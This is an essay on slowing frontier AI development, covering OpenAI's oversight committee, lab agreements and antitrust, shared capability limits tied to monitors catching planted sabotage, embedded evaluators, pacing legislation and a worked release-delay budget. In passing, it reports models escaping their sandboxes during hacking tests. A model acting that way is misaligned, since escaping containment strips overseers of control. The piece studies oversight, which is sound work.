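Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is strong enough for the harder cases. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI had agreed to appoint at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had about a month left to do so.

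A committee like this needs two or three technical employees who report to it directly, and it needs to hear about serious incidents as they happen. The public record does not show whether anyone told OpenAI's committee about the escapes in May and June while it could still have asked for the hacking tests to stop.

### Agreements between labs

A lab loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. Each can then spend several months on safety without falling behind or losing customers to a faster competitor.

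OpenAI's charter contains a strong version of this idea. OpenAI has committed to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is careful, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. That would remove the leading lab's most dangerous rival. But the commitment depends on OpenAI judging the other project close enough and careful enough. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the commitment still stands. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says more mildly that it expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it proceeds.

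Antitrust law makes such cooperation difficult. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a pact to postpone new models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Sharing a method for testing sandboxes carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

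The labs' position also gives officials a reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Amodei may be sincere, as Karpf is willing to suppose, but that does not make him the right person to set everyone's pace.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

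On November 30, Altman and Brockman set out their shared limits on AI's abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. A lab might promise not to train a model below a certain loss until its monitors can catch, say, 99 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. Each lab could adopt the same limit separately, which probably carries less antitrust risk than a formal agreement but also makes the limit easier to abandon.

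The proposal gives a careful lab a condition to meet before it continues, which is better than waiting an arbitrary number of weeks. But as Constantin noted, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, and without a number the limit cannot delay any lab. A lab could also stay above the permitted loss while using reinforcement learning to make its model much more dangerous, so the limits would need to cover the model's abilities as well.

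### Checking that a rival has stopped

Labs that agree on a limit still need to know that the others are keeping to it. An outsider can see that a company has not released a model, but not whether it is training one. A lab could also announce a pause in reinforcement learning and use the same chips for pretraining.

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, as some bank supervisors do in banks, with access similar to an employee's. They would check the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for them to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing across uses. The last would be the most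 useful for checking a pause, because a lab that had really stopped a large training run would have a lot of freed computing to account for.

Evaluators would still have to keep secrets, as METR did in its study of Anthropic. A rival would receive their conclusion without most of the evidence, so it would have to trust them. Trusting them is easier if the same evaluators work inside both companies, though they would then know both companies' secrets and need excellent security.

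The White House has endorsed some of these ideas without requiring them. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a lab that slowed down under it would have no assurance that others would too.

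### Delay required by law

A law could solve several of these problems together. It would bind careless labs as well as careful ones, it could give inspectors access, and companies that obeyed it would not need a private pact. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Over Häggström's six generations, the proposed limit would add about 12 to 18 months.

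The difference between 14 days and 90 gives a rough idea of how much coordination helps. Amodei evidently thinks his company can wait four to six times as long if everyone else has to wait too.

Legislation takes time, however, and a lab with a four-month lead cannot count on a new law passing before its lead ends. A national law also does not bind foreign developers. If American labs are a year ahead of those abroad, the law can delay them for most of that year but not much longer, unless other countries adopt similar rules. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

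Amodei also has a good answer to what labs would do with the time. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, whereas current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment is much harder than Amodei believes, two years may not be enough, and a plan for delay should include a point at which the lab admits that it needs more time.

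### Worked example: a time budget

A lab can shorten its delay without skipping anything by running measures at the same time. The following budget uses invented numbers. The lab finishes training in week 0, and a negative number means work starts before then.

| Measure | Length in weeks | Starts | Ends | Weeks added to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security and isolation | 40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
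| Tests of abilities and behaviour | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Filters against misuse | 10 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Limited internal use | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Safety case | 10 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| Outside review | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Repairs and repeated tests | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Access for vetted organizations | 8 | 14 | 22 | 8 |

The measures take a total of 92 weeks of work, but the lab can open the model to the public after 22 weeks. Security takes the longest but adds nothing to the delay, because the lab started it 40 weeks early. If the lab had started security work at week 0, it would have had a finished model and no safe place to keep it for most of a year.

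Finishing a task early does not always bring the release forward. Finishing the filters two weeks early would save no time, because the tests run until week 6 anyway. Finishing the outside review two weeks early would bring the release forward by two weeks, but finishing it even earlier would gain nothing more, because the other work that comes before the repairs runs until week 8. The lab should therefore answer the reviewers' questions quickly and put extra staff on the repairs, where each week saved brings the release a week closer.

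Some delays do not push back the release. Staff do not use the model for real work until week 2, so Anthropic's 14-day wait would not change this budget. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the model out of capabilities research until between week 9 and week 13, but staff could still use it for other work from week 2, so the release date would not change.

If the lab believes it is 26 weeks ahead, the budget leaves four weeks to spare. That is too little, because a serious fault could easily take longer to repair and the estimate of the lead could be wrong by months. The lab should decide in advance which steps it would shorten under pressure. It could reasonably shorten the eight weeks with vetted organizations if they are mainly using the model to repair their own software and have nearly finished. It should avoid shortening the repeated tests, because they show whether the repairs worked.

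Suppose a rival releases a comparable model in week 10, just as the outside reviewers report a serious fault. The lab has lost its lead, but its own model is just as dangerous as before. Releasing it unrepaired would add to the danger from the rival's model, unless it were urgently needed to protect people from that model. Even then, the lab could give it to a few defenders under close supervision and spend the four weeks on repairs before releasing it more widely.
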